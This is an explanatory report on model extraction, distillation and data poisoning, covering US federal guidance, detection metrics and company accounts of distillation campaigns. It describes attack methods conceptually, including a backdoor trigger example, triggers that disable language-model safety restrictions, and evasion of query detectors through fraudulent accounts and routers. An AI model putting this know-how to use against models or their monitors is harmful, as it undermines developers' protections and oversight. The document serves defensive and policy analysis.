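# Detecting model extraction and data poisoning: what US federal AI guidance asks for and how well it works

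## The two attacks and what it means to detect them

Model extraction and data poisoning are attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) models. In model extraction, an outsider sends queries to a model and uses the answers to reproduce its abilities or its internal parameters. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training material so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. US federal documents now name both attacks and recommend ways to detect and limit them. Judging those recommendations takes some background because writers use "extraction" for several activities and "detection" for almost any countermeasure.

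### Training a model and serving it

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, developers run examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want, and adjust the parameters to shrink the gap. A spam filter learns this way from emails that people have labelled as spam or not. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two phases of training for the large language models behind chatbots. In pre-training, the model learns from enormous datasets, including much of the public internet, to predict what comes next in a text. In post-training, developers refine the model by giving it high-quality solutions to imitate or by rewarding it for solving hard problems.

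Many owners keep the parameters of a finished model on their own servers and let customers reach it through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a query and gets an answer back, often for a fee per query. Customers never see the parameters, but they can observe as much of the model's behaviour as they pay for, and that behaviour is what the owner spent money to produce. Prices and rate limits cap an attacker's query budget, which is the number of queries the attacker can make.

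### Model extraction and weight theft

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) first demonstrated model extraction against commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a smaller machine-learning company, then copied them through the query interface. The copies took between 650 and 4,013 queries and agreed with the originals on every input tested. Copying also worked against models that returned only a predicted label, without the usual confidence scores, but it took up to a hundred times as many queries.

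Those were small models. AI companies today worry mostly about distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. (Some papers call them the "surrogate" and the "victim".) *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term used to mean training the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities over possible outputs. It now also covers collecting a model's written answers or reasoning as training examples, and having a strong model grade a weaker one's attempts. CNAS also includes using the teacher to remove errors and duplicates from the student's training data. The student doesn't get the teacher's parameters in any of these cases. It may differ from the teacher in size and design but do many of the same things.

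Distillation is ordinary practice when the teacher model's owner agrees to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation without permission is a form of model extraction, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) treats it as a breach of the terms of service for Google's Gemini models. This complicates detection, because the technique is the same in both cases and the text of a query does not show whether the sender had permission.

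Another kind of extraction aims to recover a model's parameters or its architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. In the simplest case, this only requires solving simultaneous equations. A logistic regression, which adds up its weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, has one weight per input and one constant, so a model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns. Each answer that includes a precise probability supplies one equation, and Tramèr's team showed that 101 random queries will very probably be enough to solve for the unknowns.

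Neural networks are far harder to extract. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites research showing that exact recovery is impossible in general, and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in the worst case. The taxonomy also cites a case of partial recovery, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used queries to learn the internal width of commercial language models and, in essence, the parameters of one layer.

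Some attackers want to copy a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, rather than obtain a model's general abilities or parameters. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a copy lets the attacker avoid fees on future queries and, if the original is a spam or malware filter, study what gets past it. These attackers want the copy to give the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, whereas a distiller mostly cares whether the student does the task well.

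The NIST glossary defines model extraction as an attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters, which on its face leaves out distillation. Google uses the term to mean distillation through legitimate access. A company that reports "controls against model extraction" could mean either, so a reviewer should ask which. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include attacks that recover a model's training data or hidden instructions. These attacks leak text and need their own defences.

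Weight theft, which means breaking into a system and taking the file of parameters, is a separate problem from distillation. The intruder gets the model itself and, according to RAND's 2024 study of how to secure weights, needs only computing power and knowledge of the architecture to run it without restriction. The weights may themselves reveal the architecture. A distiller gets an imitation without downloading the teacher model's weights, and Sokhansanj points out that the teacher remains a black box. The defences against the two barely overlap. CNAS observes that US companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to protect their weights, and that distillation bypasses all of this because it needs no access to them. Query monitoring, in turn, does not stop someone from breaking in and taking the weights. Side-channel attacks, which infer a model's design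 from signals such as the hardware's electromagnetic emissions, fall somewhere between the two, and NIST classifies them as extraction.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

NIST's taxonomy sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker is after and by what the attacker controls.

Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything until it is unusable. In an early example from 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam they had filled with words common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks usually detectable because they lower the accuracy figures that developers already monitor.

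Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect it. A real incident at VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, fits this description. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. The taxonomy calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

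In backdoor poisoning, the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a city office trains a model to sort incoming letters into "urgent" and "routine", and an attacker adds letters to the training set. Each added letter contains the word "marigold" and is labelled "routine", even if it reports a gas leak. The model learns to associate "marigold" with "routine" while also learning the normal sorting task.

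| Letter | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a smell of gas in the stairwell." | urgent | urgent |
| "When does the library open?" | routine | routine |
| "There is a smell of gas in the stairwell. Marigold." | urgent | routine |

The office tests its model on ordinary letters, which do not mention marigolds, and finds nothing wrong. In a language model, the planted behaviour can be more serious than misfiling a letter. Vassilev and colleagues describe triggers that switch off a model's safety restrictions and others that make it summarise text wrongly.

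Model poisoning tampers directly with a model's parameters instead of its training data. It can happen when many participants jointly train a shared model and one of them sends malicious updates, or when someone publishes a doctored model for others to download and build on. It is related to data poisoning but distinct from it, and can produce the same backdoor. An organisation that adopts a doctored model can inspect all of its own training data and find no sign of the attack.

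### Where an attack can be seen

There are five places to look, and few organisations can look in all of them.

Checking the training data can reveal poisoning before anyone pays to train a model on that data, but it cannot reveal model extraction. Poisoned examples tend to differ from ordinary ones, so filters can look for those differences. However, Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned examples in a very large collection may be very difficult, and that filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. A firm that licenses a ready-made model may never see its training data.

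That firm can still examine the finished model by studying its parameters, if it has them, or by searching for inputs that trigger strange behaviour. Poisoned data and direct tampering both leave traces in the model, but extraction does not, because answering a query does not alter the teacher's parameters.

Extraction is usually visible only across many queries. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks innocent until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. CNAS divides what a provider can observe into the content of prompts, the identity behind an account, the network a request comes from, and behaviour over time. A developer sees all this on its own API, but may see little or none of it when customers reach the model through a cloud company that has promised to keep their traffic private. Queries can also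 reveal that someone is using a backdoor, if the operator recognises the trigger.

An operator can also check whether the model's answers reveal material that is especially useful for training a student model, such as full step-by-step reasoning, which Google says attackers have tried to get Gemini to reveal. An answer that makes no sense for its input may be the first sign of a backdoor. Once the answers are sent, the owner can't control or see how they are used, because the attacker trains the student on its own machines.

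A model trained this way may later appear as a rival product, and the teacher's owner can test it for signs that it was trained on the teacher's answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. One is to look for a provenance signal, a hidden statistical mark that the owner placed in the teacher's answers in the hope that any student would inherit it. The other is a lineage test, which needs no such preparation. The owner puts the same diagnostic questions to the suspect and to unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the teacher more than the unrelated models do.

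### Preventing, detecting, blunting and proving

Guidance often lists countermeasures together even though they do different jobs. The NIST taxonomy, for example, names limits on queries, detection of suspicious queries and sturdier architectures as mitigations for extraction. A limit on queries works even if nobody notices an attack, but a detector only helps stop one if somebody acts on the alarm. The table lists the different jobs, with an example of each for both attacks.

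| Job | Against extraction | Against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent: keep the attack from happening | Verify who opens an account; cap the number of queries | Restrict who can change training data; check downloaded files against the publisher's digital fingerprints |
| Detect: notice it | Monitor queries and accounts | Screen the data for odd examples; search the finished model for a trigger |
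| Blunt: make it less useful if it gets through | Alter answers so that they train a student poorly | Train several models on separate parts of the data and let them vote |
| Prove afterwards: establish what happened | Look for a provenance signal; run a lineage test | Trace bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it |

Anti-distillation alters a model's answers so that they degrade a student model trained on them but remain useful to users. It is easy to mistake for detection because companies announce the two together. Google, for instance, says in a single sentence that it detects and disrupts extraction and that it has real-time defences which can "degrade student model performance". Researchers do not agree on how to classify these defences either. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has headings for attack detection,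 attack prevention, ownership verification and combinations of these, but no separate heading for anti-distillation.

The evidence for a defence matters more than its label. Liu and colleagues tested ten defences against extraction and declined to combine the results into one score, because different kinds of defence have different measures of success. A query detector is judged by how well it separates extraction traffic from ordinary use, anti-distillation by how much worse the student turns out, a provenance signal by whether the mark shows up in the student, and a lineage test by how cleanly it separates real descendants from unrelated models. Success on one measure does not imply success on another, so a report on student performance is not evidence of detection. A provenance signal can survive intact in a student that has copied everything the attacker wanted, and a provider that ruins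 a student's training may still be unable to show who trained it.

### Detection rates, false alarms and attackers who adapt

Two figures describe how well a detector separates attacks from innocent cases. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that it flags. If a provider replays 100 known extraction campaigns and the detector flags 90, the detection rate is 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. If it flags 20 out of 1,000 honest customers, the false alarm rate is 2 percent. Technical papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

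The detection rate and the false alarm rate mean little on their own, since a detector that flags everyone has a perfect detection rate. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest customers, so a supplier who quotes only one rate leaves out half the result. Both rates also depend on what counts as a case. Liu and colleagues score batches of queries, while another team might score single prompts, whole accounts or finished models. A 2 percent false alarm rate per prompt is a very different burden from 2 percent per customer. Even together, the two rates don't show how many alarms are real, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks.

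Both figures also depend on who was attacking during the test. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses the defence and changes tactics in response. Liu and colleagues include two such attackers, who reword the teacher's marked answers before training on them. The researchers train a new student on the reworded text and examine that student, because rewording might remove the mark, make the text worse for training, or both, and they can't tell which from the text alone. A detection rate measured only against attackers who don't know about the detector is closer to a best case than to a forecast. Vassilev and colleagues likewise warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries, and that defenders should use these measures "with caution".

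## What the federal documents ask for

US federal bodies have named data poisoning and the copying of models in official documents since at least January 2023. Nearly all of these documents are voluntary guidance. The exception is the 2026 defence authorisation act, which places duties on the Department of Defense and, through the department's purchasing rules, will also affect its AI suppliers. The agencies at first listed the attacks as concerns and have since moved to recommending particular countermeasures, but they have said very little about how well a countermeasure has to work.

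### NIST's framework and its companions

NIST published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It lists data poisoning as a common security concern, along with model extraction, which it describes as "the exfiltration of models" through "AI system endpoints" (the addresses to which software sends queries). NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document how secure their systems are, but it does not ask them to run a detector for either attack.

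NIST also states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk to accept. A company with weak defences can therefore claim to follow the framework, provided it has assessed the risk and recorded its decision to accept it. A reviewer who hears that a supplier "aligns with the AI RMF" should ask to see that assessment, because the claim alone does not show how strong the defences are. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* suggests a more useful reading, in which federal agencies use the framework to map, measure and manage the threats in NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks.

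In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, or AI 600-1. (A profile applies a general framework to one technology or sector.) It is also voluntary, but it names both data poisoning and model extraction in a list of attacks that organisations should test through red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weak points. Red-teaming may show that an outsider could copy the model, but it can't show whether someone is doing so, so this request doesn't cover detection. NIST also doesn't specify how many queries the red team should get or what result would count as a pass.

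The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, gives the most detail on countermeasures and their weaknesses. It advises caution about relying on query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Its stated purpose is to "inform other standards and future practice guides" by giving them a common vocabulary (NIST, 2025). It sets no requirements, so a claim that a product "meets AI 100-2" does not show that the product has passed any test. Its definitions still matter, because later documents borrow the term "extraction" without keeping to NIST's narrow definition.

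### Guidance on training data

Two months later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) addressed data poisoning in an information sheet called *AI Data Security*. Agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also signed it. The sheet is advisory and is meant for organisations that use AI in their operations, particularly defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

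The sheet lists three main risks: maliciously modified, or "poisoned", data; weaknesses in the data supply chain; and data drift, the gradual change that makes old training data a poor guide to new inputs. The agencies recommend that organisations record where data came from, verify files with cryptographic hashes, sign approved changes and restrict access. They also ask organisations to run anomaly detection before training and remove suspicious examples. The sheet covers data but not queries to the finished model, so an organisation could follow every recommendation and still have no way to notice someone copying the model.

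The sheet is much more exact about encryption and storage than about anomaly detection. For encryption and storage, the agencies cite established standards such as AES-256 and FIPS 140-3, and an assessor can check a product against those. They had no such standard to cite for anomaly detection, and they don't say what share of poisoned examples a filter should catch or how much good data it may discard. Two organisations could both report that they "screen training data for anomalies" even if one's filter catches most poisoned examples and the other's catches almost none.

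### Fitting AI into existing security rules

NIST's next two projects tried to add AI to rules that security staff already follow. In August 2025 it published a concept paper on control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular situation. Federal agencies must use controls from this catalogue to protect their own systems. NIST proposed overlays for organisations that use generative AI, organisations that fine-tune predictive models, users of single AI agents, users of several agents working together, and AI developers.

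Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for values that the organisation chooses, such as how often to review a log, and an overlay can fill in those blanks. A performance figure would therefore fit more naturally in an overlay than in any of the frameworks, but the concept paper did not include one.

In December 2025 NIST followed with a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596. The draft applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attacks that use AI. Extraction and poisoning fall under the first of these. Detection is one of the framework's six functions, so under the draft, organisations should monitor their AI systems and analyse possible attacks. NIST proposed a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome. These priorities show what to work on first but don't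 define when the work is good enough. The profile is voluntary, and a supplier who cites it should say which version it used.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress wrote both terms into law on 18 December 2025, though in different sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), as given in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, a deadline that fell on 16 June 2026. The policy must cover protection against threats including "model tampering", "model extraction" and "supply chain attacks". It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems so that they withstand "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The section does not name poisoning, though it would fit under several of these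 headings. Congress also asked for a review of how effective the department's existing practices were, with a report due by 31 August 2026.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a procurement provision, lists "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks" among the supply-chain risks that a new security framework must cover. The framework must also address adversarial tampering and the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data. The Secretary must then amend the defence procurement regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors implement the framework. The requirement applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under contract, and it covers training data, source code and model weights as well as the finished system.

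Congress came closest to asking for a measure of performance in this section, which requires the framework to include a plan that "provides metrics for measuring progress and effectiveness". Congress did not choose the metrics, and it told the Secretary to weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the security benefit. It set no date for the contract rules and asked only for a progress report within 180 days. A contractor's obligations therefore depend on the rules the department writes and the terms of each contract.

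The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning among the risks that section 1512 covers, but the term appears in section 1513, not section 1512. The difference matters to anyone drafting a compliance document because section 1512 governs the department's own policy, while section 1513 is how requirements reach contractors.

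Section 1513 could also make controls that are now optional for private companies a condition of defence contracts. Congress told the Secretary to build on the department's current scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity and to draw as far as possible on existing reference documents, "including the NIST Special Publication 800 series", which contains the catalogue behind NIST's overlays. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* suggests that the requirements may also help to set de facto standards outside the national security sector.

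AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces a third provision, which requires the NSA's director to develop guidance for defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries", including strategies for detecting and responding to their attacks. The guidance may be classified. The section uses the broad words "theft" and "sabotage" without defining them, so it is unclear whether distillation through a paid account counts as theft.

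### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

In 2026 the federal documents began to concentrate on distillation. An exception was the NSA's paper that year on AI supply chains, which returns to the security of the data, models and other components that an organisation gets from outside. Like the 2025 data sheet, it is advisory, and it does not cover what a customer might extract through queries.

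The White House addressed distillation on 23 April 2026 in memorandum NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his warning that this copying lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out safeguards. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the steps he announced include sharing information with US AI companies about attempts at unauthorised large-scale distillation, helping companies coordinate with one another, and looking for ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

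These are commitments by the government, and the memorandum cannot bind private companies. Sharing information about an attack is also different from telling a company how to find one. The memorandum does not cover data poisoning.

The most specific federal request came on 8 September 2026, in joint advisory AA26-251A. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models in this way. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account of the practice. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is also a legitimate research technique. They recommend that US AI companies take three immediate actions:

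1. **Detect and mitigate.** Companies should detect "anomalous and malicious prompts, accounts, networks, and behaviors" and watch for certain patterns of account use.
2. **Change responses.** Companies should "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that the attacker gains less from them.
3. **Share intelligence.** Companies should "correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms, and API aggregators", the last being services that offer many companies' models through one interface.

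The advisory has no legal force and gives no figures for any of the three actions. The agencies do not say what share of campaigns a company should expect to catch or how many honest customers it may wrongly flag. Reviewing a spreadsheet of its heaviest users once a month would be enough for a company to say truthfully that it looks for anomalous accounts.

The call to alter responses is a request for anti-distillation. The word "suspected" makes it depend on the detector, since the company has to decide which customers get altered answers. If the detector is wrong, an honest customer gets a worse answer and may never find out, because the change is subtle. The agencies don't say how strong the suspicion must be before this is acceptable, or how much worse a student model trained on the altered answers must turn out for the measure to count as a success.

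Sharing intelligence can help companies detect campaigns that each of them sees only in part. According to the agencies, the campaigns spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one notices. Each company's share of the queries may look ordinary until somebody combines them all. But the recommendation doesn't specify what companies should share or how quickly, and cloud providers that have promised to keep customer traffic private will need to know both before they can take part.

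The agencies report that attackers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, and that they check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. So a company that blocks an account may only move the traffic elsewhere, and a company that alters its answers has to assume that attackers are looking for the changes. This is a reason to test both defences against an adaptive attacker, rather than only check that they are in place.

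The agencies write of the "extraction of proprietary functionalities and capabilities", which falls outside the definition of model extraction in NIST's glossary. Controls against model extraction as NIST defines it may therefore do nothing that the agencies ask for in the advisory.

### From "AI" to "SI"

Three weeks after the advisory, in an executive order of 29 September, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes, according to Giella (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

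The order defines the new term, "super intelligence" (SI), as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, although researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, including an ordinary spam filter. A document whose title refers to super intelligence can therefore apply to an organisation that uses only simple models.

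Statutes keep the old term, so the defence act still refers to AI. The definition may change, since Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Meanwhile, Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for federal guidance should try both terms.

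NIST adopted the new term quickly. Its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the term as its title and lists its last revision as the day after the order. Some offices have new names too. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. Both contributed to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an October paper from NIST, NSA and CISA.

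That October paper is about AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. The agencies' definition excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source", so the paper doesn't cover model extraction or data poisoning. Readers could easily mistake it for guidance on those attacks because it sets out ten voluntary practices and has a stage called "Detect". A company that follows all ten practices may have better logs and faster responses, but it can't cite the paper as evidence that it looks for extraction or poisoning.

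### The November draft of NIST's taxonomy

NIST published SP 2400-102, a draft successor to its attack taxonomy, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. Its authors are again Vassilev and colleagues, who work at NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. The abstract repeats the wording of the 2025 edition but replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems". The keywords include data poisoning and still use the term "artificial intelligence".

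The main change is in emphasis. In its notice to subscribers, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which can take actions as well as answer questions, and on ways to mitigate those attacks. The draft also adds a separate index of these attacks. It is intended for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern agentic systems.

NIST still presents the document as a source of terms for "other standards and future practice guides". Any required tests and pass marks would belong in those later documents. Organisations can use the comment period to ask NIST to align its definition of model extraction with how the advisory uses the term. Until NIST issues a final version, a contract that cites the taxonomy should name the edition.

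### Bills before Congress

Two bills would take federal policy on distillation further, but neither is law. The more advanced is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, the day before the White House memorandum (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The vote was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which lists House and Senate passage as pending. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

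The bill aims mainly at attackers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would order an assessment of foreign extraction attacks on closed American models and create a public list of the perpetrators. It would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that face export restrictions. According to PolicyRisk's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, AI developers would get published guidance on best practice and a confidential channel for sharing information with the Commerce Department. The initial assessment would be due in 180 days and a report to Congress in 210.

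The think tank Center for Data Innovation (2026) considers the bill a good way to address extraction, since existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough to deal with it on this scale. But it objects that the bill defines extraction too broadly, by relying heavily on violations of a company's terms of service. This is a strong objection because each company writes its own terms and can change them, so the same queries could count as an attack on one model and ordinary use of another.

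The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides announced in October 2026, is meant to address the gap in technical guidance. It would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the legitimate sharing that surrounds open models, which would fill a gap in its current glossary. The limit to four countries is a foreign policy choice and a poor guide to engineering, because a provider often can't tell where a customer is and a domestic competitor can use the same methods.

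Neither bill is mainly about poisoning, but a Senate bill, S. 4656, does address it. The text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, lists the "poisoning, corruption, manipulation, or unauthorized alteration" of training data, and extends this to fine-tuning data, the document collections that models retrieve from, saved copies of models, and monitoring systems. It also lists the discovery of flaws that could permit extraction. This list is wider than the defence act's and would include tampering with the systems an operator uses to detect an attack.

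### The documents compared

The table covers the documents federal bodies have issued and the sections Congress has enacted. "None" in the last column means the document sets no required performance level for the countermeasure in that row.

| Document | Attack named | Countermeasure named | Force | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | Poisoning; "exfiltration of models" | Evaluate and document security | Voluntary | None; each organisation sets its own risk tolerance |
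| NIST AI 600-1 (July 2024) | Both | Red-teaming | Voluntary | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 (March 2025) | Both | Query limits, detection of suspicious queries, data filtering | Voluntary reference work | None |
| *AI Data Security* (May 2025) | Poisoning | Provenance records, hashes, signatures, anomaly detection | Voluntary | Standards for encryption and storage; none for anomaly detection |
| NIST control overlays (concept paper, August 2025) | Threats to AI systems generally | Adapted SP 800-53 controls | Concept paper; no force yet | None |
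| NIST IR 8596 (draft, December 2025) | Attacks on AI systems generally | Monitoring and analysis, among other outcomes | Voluntary; draft | None; priorities only |
| Defence act, section 1512 (December 2025) | Extraction | Department-wide policy with testing and monitoring | Binds the Defense Department | None in the statute |
| Defence act, section 1513 (December 2025) | Poisoning | Security framework and contract rules | Binds the department; reaches contractors through procurement rules | Calls for metrics but sets none |
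| Defence act, section 6601 (December 2025) | Theft and sabotage generally | NSA security guidance | Binds the NSA to write it | None in the statute |
| NSA paper on AI supply chains (2026) | Supply-chain risks | Supply-chain security measures | Voluntary | None for detecting either attack |
| Memorandum NSTM-4 (April 2026) | Distillation | Information sharing and coordination | Executive policy; does not bind companies | None |
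| Advisory AA26-251A (September 2026) | Distillation | Detection, altered responses, shared intelligence | Voluntary | None for the three actions |
| NIST SP 2400-102 (draft, November 2026) | Poisoning, among other attacks | A taxonomy of mitigations | Voluntary; draft | None; supplies terms for later standards |

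## Why the documents came to name these attacks

NIST listed data poisoning and the copying of models as security concerns in January 2023, two years before American companies began publicly accusing Chinese rivals of large-scale distillation. Those accusations explain why federal advice on distillation became so specific in 2026, but not why the documents first named these attacks. Advice on poisoning became more specific in 2025 without any comparable accusation. It came mostly from experiments and from worries about where developers get their training data.

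### From DeepSeek's R1 to the OpenAI memo

The dispute over distillation began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the first models after OpenAI's o1 that could reason through problems step by step. 404 Media reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were soon investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's outputs without authorisation. David Sacks, who had just joined the Trump administration, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

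A House committee nevertheless concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to Congress, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, also pointed out that V3, the model underneath R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because the public web contains many of ChatGPT's answers and a model could learn to identify itself this way from ordinary web pages.

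OpenAI made more specific claims in a memo to the House China committee on 12 February 2026. According to The News International, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. According to Mahmood, OpenAI reported similar behaviour from other Chinese companies and some university laboratories, as well as attacks originating in Russia. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says OpenAI released the memo publicly. The account records behind it are not public, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI linked an account to a DeepSeek employee.

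Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own findings the same day. In one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, someone tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time. It blamed private companies and researchers around the world for extraction attempts, and said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. It did not name a company or a country, but Mahmood and Helen Toner testified to Congress in April that Google had accused Chinese firms.

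### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It later accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). In September it released more figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By then it was accusing seven laboratories in China, according to CyberScoop. The September figures below come from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and the Chinese finance site 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026).

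| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Six weeks, reported by July 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | Johnson |
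| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | Internazionale |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 | 金融界 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No separate figure | 金融界 |

DeepSeek attracted most of the early political attention but accounted for less than one percent of the exchanges in the February disclosure. The accounts in the disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an honest business customer could easily exceed.

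Anthropic said it had attributed each February campaign to a company "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and compared the timing with the company's public product plans.

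This is the right kind of evidence for linking accounts to a company, but Anthropic published only a description of it. The public has one prompt that approximates the real ones, but no addresses or query logs. Anthropic also gave no estimate of how many honest accounts it might have counted by mistake. Some outsiders have seen more than the public has, because Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

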